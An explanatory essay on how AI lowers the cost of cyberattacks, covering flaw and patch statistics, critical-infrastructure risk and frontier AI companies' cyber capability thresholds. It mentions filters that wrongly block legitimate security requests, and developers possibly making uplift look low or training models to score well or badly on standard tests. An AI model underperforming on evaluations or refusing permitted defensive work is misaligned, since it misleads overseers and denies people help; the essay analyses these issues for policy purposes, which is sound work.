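Suppose a criminal attacks 1,000 clinics, gets into 100, goes unnoticed in 50 of those and collects a ransom from 10 of the 50. If cheaper adaptation lets the criminal attack 10,000 clinics and the success rate at each step stays the same, the criminal will collect 100 ransoms.

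The gang's income probably won't rise tenfold, because negotiating ransoms and laundering the money take labour. If it can handle only 20 ransoms, its income will only double. The clinics it has no time to negotiate with may still have locked files, so the harm can grow faster than the income. If clinics respond by patching sooner, and the share the gang breaks into falls from 10% to 1%, the number of ransoms drops back to ten. A shortage of negotiators or money mules doesn't limit an attacker who wants only to cause disruption, because that attacker has no money to collect.

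Attackers often move much faster than defenders. According to figures from the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that hospital systems take an average of 471 days to install fixes.

If attackers need seven days to produce an exploit, a hospital that patches after 471 days is exposed for 464 of them. Cutting the attackers' time to one day adds six days to that exposure, or about 1%. For an organisation that patches in ten days, the same change triples the exposure, from three days to nine. Faster adaptation therefore matters most to organisations that patch promptly. For those that patch slowly, a growing number of attackers is a bigger threat than faster adaptation.

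The clinics' booking program has a real counterpart in OpenEMR, a free health-record program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. More than 100 flaws in it became public in November 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies that the security company VulnCheck set up in seven countries to attract attackers. Attacks on five of the flaws began within 24 hours of being listed in the public register. Over the next 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, some of which succeeded. The attacks used only eight flaws and came from only 12 internet addresses, so a handful of people could have been behind all of them.

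### Twice as many flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November, and that the counting site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for the whole of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. It also says that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, much the same share as before.

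Because the total doubled, a steady share means about twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4%, there would have been about 670 in 2025 and 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Both figures are inferred from the published totals and are not counts of attacks.

Google's own tracking points the same way, though it covers far fewer flaws. Woollacott (2026) gives the figures in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*:

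| Exploited flaws tracked by Google, per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | 71% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 38% |
| Others, by subtraction | 2.5 | 7 | 180% |

If Google's total includes its zero-days, known flaws account for most of the growth, which is what cheaper adaptation should produce. But attackers also had many more known flaws to choose from, since the number published each month more than doubled between January and August. If adaptation alone had become cheaper, the share of known flaws that attackers exploit should have risen, but VulnCheck's figure for that share has not.

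The doubling is uncertain. Zero Day Clock, the public data set, warns against dividing exploited flaws by published ones because more organisations can now file entries in the register, so some of the growth in published flaws may reflect better record-keeping. The site found 674 flaws that catalogues first listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. That pace, about 1,000 a year, is lower than the inferred 1,400. However, about 40,000 of the year's flaws appeared after August, and attackers have had little time to use them.

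Whether a flaw is listed as exploited also depends on who is monitoring for attacks. VulnCheck added all eight OpenEMR flaws to its catalogue after seeing attacks on its decoys, while the US government's catalogue contained none of them.

Other measures have grown more slowly. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and technical write-ups by mid-August. At that pace, the year's total would be about 40% higher than in 2025. AI has increased the number of postings, but the researchers most often rejected postings because they contained no exploit code.

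The number of exploited flaws could double without doubling the damage, because each flaw counts once whether attackers use it on one clinic or 10,000. An attacker who already has a reliable way into most clinics gains little from a second one. Extra flaws matter more when they expose organisations that had no other weakness.

Defenders meanwhile have twice as many flaws to assess, though few will ever matter. A clinic that could identify in advance the 1.4% that matter could safely leave the rest for later. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation and each system's exposure and importance to the business, as well as severity scores.

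### The backlog of fixes

A flaw a defender has found remains dangerous until someone fixes it. Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure".

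That comparison is unfair, because the larger number consists of candidates that a model has suggested. Outside reviewers had checked only about a sixth of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026):

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
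| Confirmed flaws | 6,009 |
| Entries marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Entries marked as fixed | 217 |

The fixes amount to 0.6% of the candidates and 4% of the disclosed flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) attributes a later figure of 629 confirmed patches to Anthropic, which raises the share of disclosed flaws fixed to 12%. The public record also leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners found and quietly fixed in their own products, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026). Even with 629 patches, more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software still had no confirmed fix.

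Some reports use up maintainers' time for little benefit. Of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanning service, curl's developers rejected 19. They confirmed six, all low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

Attackers seem to have exploited few of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to the company and knew of attacks on two of them, or 0.45%. At the usual rate of 1.4%, about six would have been attacked, but chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 20. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

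Waiting is dangerous because somebody else may find the same flaw. The number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from two to about 1,670 between early September and early November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. An attacker with a similar model may also find the flaws that a second defender can find.

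At RAND's pre-AI rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that outsiders would find and disclose a secret flaw during a 90-day wait is about 1.4%. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, the chance would be about 13% over 90 days and 5% over 30 days.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives faster rediscovery as a reason for shortening its deadlines. From January 2027, the company will normally allow 30 days before publishing a serious flaw and 45 days for any other, instead of 90. It has also given another 30 days to maintainers already past the old deadline on serious flaws.

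A shorter disclosure deadline pushes maintainers to act, but if it passes without a fix, attackers can read about the vulnerability instead of having to find it themselves. Anthropic will agree on longer timetables for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure, which leaves some of the most important systems exposed for the longest time.

### Who can make better use of AI?

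Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Part of his reasoning, Martin reports, is that an attacker gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Automated tools do well on tasks with such feedback. A defender often cannot tell whether a change has prevented an attack, since nothing visible happens either way.

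Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can usually try again after a failed exploit, but a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the defender's own business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, so defenders cannot yet hand the work to agents as attackers can.

Guo, Potter and colleagues make a similar argument and add an economic model. An attacker spends *A* to attack something worth *V*. Its owner spends *D* to defend it, and the attack then succeeds with probability *p*. The attacker's expected profit is *pV* − *A*, so attacking is profitable if *p* is greater than *A*/*V*. The owner expects to lose *pV* + *D* with the defence and *V* without it, so defending saves money if *p* is less than 1 − *D*/*V*.

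A $5,000 attack on a target worth $100,000 pays if it has more than a 5% chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the chance only needs to be more than 0.5%. A $20,000 defence is worthwhile as long as it keeps the attacker's chance below 80%.

The model makes several strong assumptions:

- A successful attack takes the full value, and the attacker gains exactly what the owner loses.
- An undefended owner is certain to lose everything.
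- More spending by the attacker raises the chance of success, and more spending by the owner lowers it.
- In the early years of AI, an extra dollar helps the attacker more than it helps the owner.

The last assumption largely determines the answer. If it holds and both sides spend more, *p* rises, and in the model some owners eventually give up on defence. Guo and colleagues support the assumption with arguments much like Chismon's but do not measure it. They also acknowledge that owners often lose more than attackers gain, as WannaCry's victims did.

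The second assumption conflicts with Herley's conclusion that most people never experience most kinds of attack. If an undefended owner has a probability *q* of losing everything, defence pays when (*q* − *p*)*V* is greater than *D*. Suppose a clinic has $100,000 at stake and a 10% chance of losing it. A $20,000 defence isn't worth buying, because it saves at most $10,000 on average. If cheaper attacks raise the chance of loss to 40% and the defence brings it back down to 10%, the defence saves $30,000 on average, which is more than it costs. Cheaper attacks can therefore lead owners to invest in security instead of abandoning it, if the defence still works.

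Cheaper adaptation does cause more damage in many cases, as the NCSC found with the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. Martin reports that the agency, in its annual review, expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can monitor or change them. But the agency adds that defenders will have to invest to realise this advantage.

Owners can already find flaws in their own systems on a large scale. A British government project that used leading AI models on its own networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many times the number of confirmed patches for the flaws it found in other people's software. The internal issues may differ greatly in seriousness from those flaws, but a company that controls a system and has the staff to repair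 it can do so without waiting for anyone else.

Chismon's warning and his agency's longer-term optimism are compatible. Guo and colleagues also expect the balance to shift towards defenders as early access to new models, automatic patches and mathematical proofs that software is secure make flaws harder to find. For now, the benefits go mainly to organisations with money and skilled staff. In a 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC predicted a divide between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. Cheaper adaptation is likely to do most damage to the systems that fall behind.

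### Many small losses or one large one

Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to NCSC figures in ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). A country can absorb many separate losses because the people and businesses around each victim are still working, but it has much more trouble coping when many essential services fail together.

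Suppose attackers disable 100 water plants, and a country has five repair teams that each need a day per plant. If the plants fail one at a time, each is out of service for one day, for a total of 100 lost days. If all 100 fail at once, the last plants are out of service for 20 days, and the total is 1,050 lost days. The same number of attacks causes more than ten times the loss, not counting the further harm to towns that go without water for weeks.

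The NCSC expects AI to increase the risk to such services by 2028. In June 2026 it judged that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. In November it judged a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55–75% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. Neither judgment predicts simultaneous attacks, since attacks "at scale" could be spread over many months.

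Old equipment can let attackers cause damage without finding a new flaw. In October 2026, for example, attackers turned up the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigeration systems, and food thawed. Refrigeration elsewhere in Europe, including Britain, was also affected. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the equipment no longer received updates and was connected directly to the internet with default passwords, and that it was not an AI attack. A method that worked on one unit could work on others of the same kind.

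### Why old equipment may be easy or hard to attack

Adaptation could matter more than novelty in critical services because many of the weaknesses are already known. If equipment no longer receives updates, a published flaw can stay open until somebody replaces the machine. Building an attack on that flaw may cost almost nothing, so the cost of attacking many sites would come almost entirely from adapting and running the attack. Even state-linked attackers often use flaws that already have a patch, according to the NCSC. A model that can invent attacks, as AISI's Zero Energy test suggests some can, would help attackers most against operators that have kept their systems up to date.

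The work of preparing for each site separately has protected many of them. The attackers of Ukraine's power grid spent many months on it. A team that needed three months per water plant would take 25 years to prepare attacks on 100 plants. If AI cut the work by 90%, the team would need two and a half years, or less if it ran several agents in parallel.

That 90% is invented, and there are reasons to doubt that industrial equipment would allow it. A water plant may combine machines of different ages and makes in an arrangement that only its own engineers understand. Public information about them may be scarce, so a model has less to learn from. An attacker also needs somewhere to test the attack, and a copy of a treatment plant is much harder to obtain than a copy of a web program. Without one, the attacker may lack the feedback Chismon describes and not know whether an attack will succeed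 until it reaches the real plant. Even then, physical safety devices and staff who can take manual control may prevent the damage.

AI has made some progress on such systems, since Mythos Preview has completed AISI's simulated industrial network. But this is only weak evidence about real plants with different designs, because the simulation has a fixed target and a model can fail in it without consequences.

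Equipment that is the same everywhere is much easier to attack at scale. A supermarket chain may have hundreds of identical refrigeration units, and an attack that works on one needs little adapting to work on the others. Widely used software creates a similar risk. In October 2026, governments and companies rushed to install updates after researchers working with AI found two critical flaws in a programming language that about 70% of websites use. If attackers had found the flaws first, a single discovery could have exposed a very large number of organisations.

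A simultaneous attack is also hard to keep secret. If an intruder has a 2% chance of being noticed beforehand at each of 100 sites, and the chances are independent, the chance of going unnoticed at all of them is only 13%. With ten sites, it is 82%. One warning can protect the other sites if it reaches them in time. After the refrigeration attacks, NCSC staff worked through the night to contact organisations with the vulnerable equipment.

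Fear of retaliation, rather than cost, may deter the attackers most capable of causing such harm. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. Lower costs would not remove a government's fear of retaliation for shutting down another country's water supply, but they could let groups with less to lose carry out the same attack.

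Operators cannot rely on AI to modernise the equipment. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports expert warnings that AI cannot update old software by itself and that its mistakes could have severe real-world effects. But some protections need no new software. Changing the default passwords and disconnecting the refrigeration units from the public internet would probably have stopped the October attacks.

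## What should capability thresholds measure?

Nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 used known kinds of weakness, so a company that waits for its model to invent new attacks before adding safeguards may act too late. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published policies for managing severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and capability thresholds are a standard part of these policies. The thresholds for cyberattacks differ. OpenAI has one for scale and another for novelty, Google's depends on expected harm, and Anthropic's main safety policy has none.

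### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its lower capability threshold High. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do that by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The threshold depends on automation and scale, so the attacks can be familiar ones. OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model.

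A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help, in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel kind of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. The zero-day route requires new flaws but no new technique. OpenAI reasons that novel attacks are usually the most serious threat because they are scarce and hard to predict. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and under the framework OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

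OpenAI's models moved through these levels quickly. In December 2025 the company said it was preparing as though each new model could reach High. One reason was that scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but kept developing the model. AISI later said its Zero Energy test supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

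"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, because OpenAI can add safeguards before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous. Under it, a rating may also reflect the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, has three tiers for cyberattacks. Tier 1 includes practical help with known attack methods, Tier 2 closely follows High, and Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical. A model that helps a criminal carry out a familiar attack therefore belongs in Tier 1, but one that automates and multiplies such attacks can reach Tier 2.

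### Google, the EU and Anthropic

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do, so a model could reach the threshold by making existing attacks cheaper to adapt or by making new ones possible. But no test of a model can measure expected harm directly, because it also depends on how many people want to attack and how well their targets defend themselves.

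In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for some dangers, but not for cyberattacks. The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google has no similar level for a model that causes many moderate losses through cyberattacks. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash, now outdated, could not significantly help with high-impact attacks. That judgment would have put the model below Google's present cyber threshold.

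The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists cyber offence among four risks that developers must always assess. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers who want to follow the code, describes the danger as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model could contribute by making it much easier for people to become attackers or by greatly increasing the damage that attackers can do. This wording covers help to novices as well as scale, and the attacks don't have to be new. Under the code, each developer defines its own tiers, and at least one tier must be beyond the abilities of its current models. Two companies could therefore follow the code and put the same model in different tiers.

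Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks under its Frontier Compliance Framework, another tiered policy, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. Even without a threshold in its main policy, Anthropic applied safeguards in September 2026 when it released its strongest cyber model up to that point. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, blocked many risky requests, and only vetted users could get Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions.

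| Cyber threshold | Main trigger | Can familiar attacks trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automation and scale | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-days in many hardened systems, or a novel strategy | No |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Expected harm | Yes |
| EU code, as METR describes it | Easier entry for attackers, or greater impact | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | – |

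### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe and then use it.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In the policy's scenario, a team has millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place, so the threshold measures whether AI can replace a scarce kind of labour.

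Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 places the model above the lower threshold and below the higher one, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5 but called it much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model can evidently add considerable danger without crossing the higher threshold.

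If cyberattacks had the same two thresholds, models would probably have crossed both by spring 2026. The lower threshold would be about novices using known flaws, and by April publicly available agents could solve every challenge in RAND's trial with almost no human help. The higher would be about models that can replace elite researchers, and Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as those researchers at finding flaws.

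The comparison has a limit, however. A known biological weapon could kill thousands of people in a single attack, so it makes sense to act as soon as a model helps novices make one. An old exploit causes a catastrophe only if attackers use it on thousands of targets, such as clinics, or on a few systems that many people depend on. A threshold for known cyberattacks therefore has to account for scale, as OpenAI's High level does.

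### What a novelty threshold misses

Suppose a model makes a familiar attack so cheap that criminals use it on 50,000 small organisations, each of which loses $40,000, for a total of $2 billion. A company that tested only for new abilities would find nothing to report, because the attack uses only public flaws and old techniques. The autumn attacks were a real example, though their scale is unknown.

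This is an example of the collapse in costs that Rodriguez and colleagues fear. Skilled criminals could already carry out such attacks but could not afford to do so often. To capture that danger, a threshold has to measure how much an attack costs as well as whether it is possible.

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new" compared with what was possible with the tools available in 2021. An outcome can count as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of attacker who can now achieve it. A fraud that once needed a trained team could therefore qualify if one novice can now commit it for a few dollars, provided the harm is severe enough.

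The required severity is a bigger obstacle. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, at more than $10 billion, would have fallen far short. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower bar, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. NotPetya would have met it. The invented attack on 50,000 organisations might not, even though it costs twice as much, because it could count as 50,000 separate incidents. Attacks that are easy to adapt tend to cause losses spread across many incidents in this way.

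A novelty threshold is still worth keeping because a new attack can reach organisations that patch promptly, and may expose all of them at once. The criticism applies to policies that have only a novelty threshold, and none of the cyber policies compared here is like that. It applies less strongly to OpenAI's two levels, because a model can reach High using only old attacks.

### Objections to a threshold based on cost

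The cost of an attack tends to fall gradually, which makes any particular cost threshold look arbitrary. Suppose the price of a successful attack halves every six months. If one expert wants safeguards when the price reaches $1,000 and another when it reaches $100, their proposed start dates are about 20 months apart, and neither can point to anything special that happens at the chosen price.

One of the sample tiers in METR's template sets a less arbitrary threshold, beginning where a model can carry out damaging attacks at a cost similar to or below that of human experts. The template's proposed test is whether the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a typical expert eight hours. The strongest models of February 2026 reached that success rate only on tasks of about three hours, but a later version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's 20-hour range more often than not. Models therefore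 seem to have crossed METR's sample threshold during 2026, although one simulated network is weak evidence.

Costs also don't always fall gradually. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, but its successors succeeded for a few hundred dollars. If a model never succeeds, the cost of a successful attack has no upper limit. A small improvement in ability can then make an attack affordable very quickly, and a company that tracks only the price gets little warning.

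A stronger objection is that much of the fall in cost comes from ordinary programming skill. A model that can make old software run on a new system can probably help do the same for an exploit. OpenAI's August announcement described advances in coding and cybersecurity together. A threshold low enough to include every model that makes adaptation cheaper might also include every good programming assistant.

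That would be a serious problem if crossing a threshold meant removing the skill, but companies can restrict only some of its uses. When Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5 detected a request related to cyberattacks, an older and weaker model answered instead. Fable 5 therefore did about as well on cyber tests as the older model, while customers kept its full ability for other programming. This works best when an attack looks different from normal work, but adapting a known exploit may look much like fixing a bug.

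Filters also block defenders. In a hypothetical example, a company receives a million security requests, 1,000 of them from attackers. Its filter blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, so it stops 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. A lower threshold would put such filters on more models, including the cheap ones that small organisations are most likely to use.

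Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless requests because it has chosen a wide safety margin. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions, but a volunteer who maintains a small software project may not have the time or credentials to do so.

The company has also loosened its restrictions to help defenders. In July 2026, it listed finding flaws among the high-risk activities its safeguards restricted. By September, anyone using Fable 5.1 could search source code for flaws. Finding an unknown flaw is part of building an attack, so a rule based purely on novelty would have restricted it early. But it is also one of the most useful things a model can do for defenders, who can fix the flaw without writing an exploit.

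### Pricing a basket of attacks

A single price per successful attack would not be very informative, because attacks differ so much in difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues propose something like a consumer price index. Researchers could price the same basket of attacks whenever a new model comes out, just as statisticians price the same basket of goods each year to measure inflation.

The result would depend on which tasks were in the basket. Before AI, reproducing a known flaw took about $250 of labour and writing a full exploit about $12,700. In published tests, AI did similar jobs for about $9 and $2,000 in model fees. The price of a basket with one of each falls by 84%. If the basket has 100 known flaws for every full exploit, which is closer to what mass attackers do, its price falls by 92%, leaving half as large a share of the original price. These figures come from different tests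 and leave out human supervision, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of the true fall.

In 2026 a basket like this would have shown very low prices for known flaws in simple software, and much higher but still affordable prices for hard targets such as Windows. Unlike a novelty test, it would also have shown how many more attackers could afford each kind of attack. It would not have shown how many of them attacked anyone.

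### Finding the bottlenecks

DeepMind's method begins by identifying bottlenecks, the stages of a cyberattack that hold attackers up. Rodriguez and colleagues drew up seven typical attacks from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google had recorded from more than 20 countries. They divided each attack into stages and considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge a human attacker would need for each stage, and how hard it would be to repeat the work on more targets. They then wrote 50 new challenges to test whether a model could do the work at the bottlenecks.

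A hypothetical attack shows why thresholds should focus on bottlenecks. If the attack takes 100 hours, including 60 to write an exploit, a model that cuts the exploit-writing time by 90% reduces the total to 46 hours. The same percentage cut in a five-hour stage saves only 4.5 hours. A model could therefore do very well on a test of the short stage and make almost no difference to the attack.

When AI removes one bottleneck, another takes its place. In the example, 40 of the remaining 46 hours are spent on stages that the model did not speed up. The researchers therefore want the basket and the analysis updated continually.

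Gemini 2.0 Flash solved most of the easy challenges, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The researchers also concluded that tests of AI focused too much on exploits and too little on how attackers avoid detection and keep their access once they are inside.

Evidence from 2026 strengthens that warning. Exploit writing became much cheaper, but Irregular found GPT-6 Astra barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. A bottleneck analysis would probably have shown that avoiding detection and turning access into money held attackers back more than writing exploits did. It would also have shown that many attackers didn't need to write an exploit because they used stolen passwords.

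The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a similar search for bottlenecks. The method works better for choosing what to test than for setting a threshold, because someone still has to decide how far the cost of a stage may fall. It also starts from the attacks Google noticed, so it could miss a stage that matters mainly to skilled groups.

### Reporting uplift

Aguirre and colleagues want governments to require AI developers to report how much their models help attackers. They also want standard tests of this uplift, so that companies' results can be compared, and a shared database linking AI misuse to actual attacks. A policy proposal from Anthropic (June 2026) similarly called for the largest developers to test their models for offensive cyber risk, publish the results and answer to a government agency.

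A reporting rule would help outsiders judge novices' access, which neither a count of zero-days nor a price can measure, but the reports could be out of date by the time they were published. If RAND's own trial had been the required report, readers in May 2026 would have learned how little the chatbots of 2025 helped, even though agents already on sale could solve the trial's challenges. To be useful, the report would also have needed to cover what an agent can do by itself and give the date of the models tested.

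A developer could also make uplift look low by testing experts on tasks they can already do, or novices on tasks nobody can finish. Standard tests would make this harder, though developers might then train their models to do well, or badly, on those tests. A shared database of real attacks would provide a check, because it might show attackers repeatedly using a model that seemed harmless in trials.

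### Testing against defenders

A slow, noisy model can score as well as a fast, quiet one when a test lacks the active defenders that Sperisen and colleagues call for.

A rough calculation shows how much a security team could change the results for Zero Energy. If the team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder each hour, GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours, would have about a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed 15.4 hours, would have about a 20% chance. Both models succeeded in every completed run without defenders, but against a security team the newer model would be far more dangerous because it is faster.

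The 10% is invented, and a real team would not be equally alert at every hour. A 2026 test with defenders would probably have shown much lower success rates against well-guarded companies, but it would have been less informative about small organisations.

The result depends on how good the defenders are, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide which organisations it is meant to protect. Testing against several levels of defence would be more informative, but each level adds expense.

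### Compared with what?

All these measures need a baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that what matters is marginal risk, which they define as the risk an open-weight model adds beyond closed models and other existing technology. To estimate it, researchers need to know the existing risk, how well current defences work, what the model adds, and how easily defenders could respond to the addition. The paper's 2024 assessment was that automated discovery of flaws posed low marginal risk. The method is still useful, but models have improved so much since then that the assessment is largely out of date.

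The answer depends heavily on what a new model is compared with. In a hypothetical test, 5% of novices can carry out a certain attack with only the internet, 40% with a free open-weight model, and 45% with a company's new model. The new model adds 40 percentage points over the internet alone, but five over the open-weight model that novices can already download.

Companies use different baselines, sometimes within one policy:

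| Decision | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI tracks a danger at all | Tools available in 2021 |
| Whether a model reaches Google's cyber level | A world without generative AI |
| Whether a model crosses Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Whether Google can release a model that has reached a threshold | Can include other models already available |

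A fixed baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed what attackers can do. A moving baseline is more relevant to a release decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can use an equally capable one. Under Google's framework, Google's release of a model probably adds little risk if similar models are already public and have few safeguards.

A moving baseline can hide cumulative harm because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. If ten companies in turn release models that each raise expected harm by 10%, each company can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they raise expected harm to about 2.6 times its original level.

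If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report. These rules make the company's reasoning visible, but they do not limit how much risk can build up.

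### How much time a threshold buys

The companies' thresholds restrict closed models, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind them in cybersecurity. If a company puts strong safeguards on a new model, attackers may therefore have to wait about that long for an open-weight model of similar ability. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so the estimate suggests a comparable open-weight model in May or June 2027, which fits the NCSC's forecast.

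The true delay could be shorter. AISI found gaps of only four to five months on one set of tasks, and some attackers already use stolen or illegally resold access to closed models. The delay could also be longer for the hardest attacks, if open-weight developers catch up on common benchmarks first.

Six or seven months is plenty of time for an organisation that patches within ten days, but it is less than half of the 471 days that hospital systems take, on average, to install fixes. Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to a restricted model to give them time to patch. About seven months after it began, only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source maintainers had a confirmed patch.

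The gap also affects which abilities are still worth restricting. Open-weight models can already turn some known flaws into working attacks, so a new threshold for that ability on closed models would come too late to keep it from attackers, though it could still make the best tools harder to get. No open-weight model has yet matched the Astra models on Zero Energy, so safeguards on models at that level can give defenders more time.
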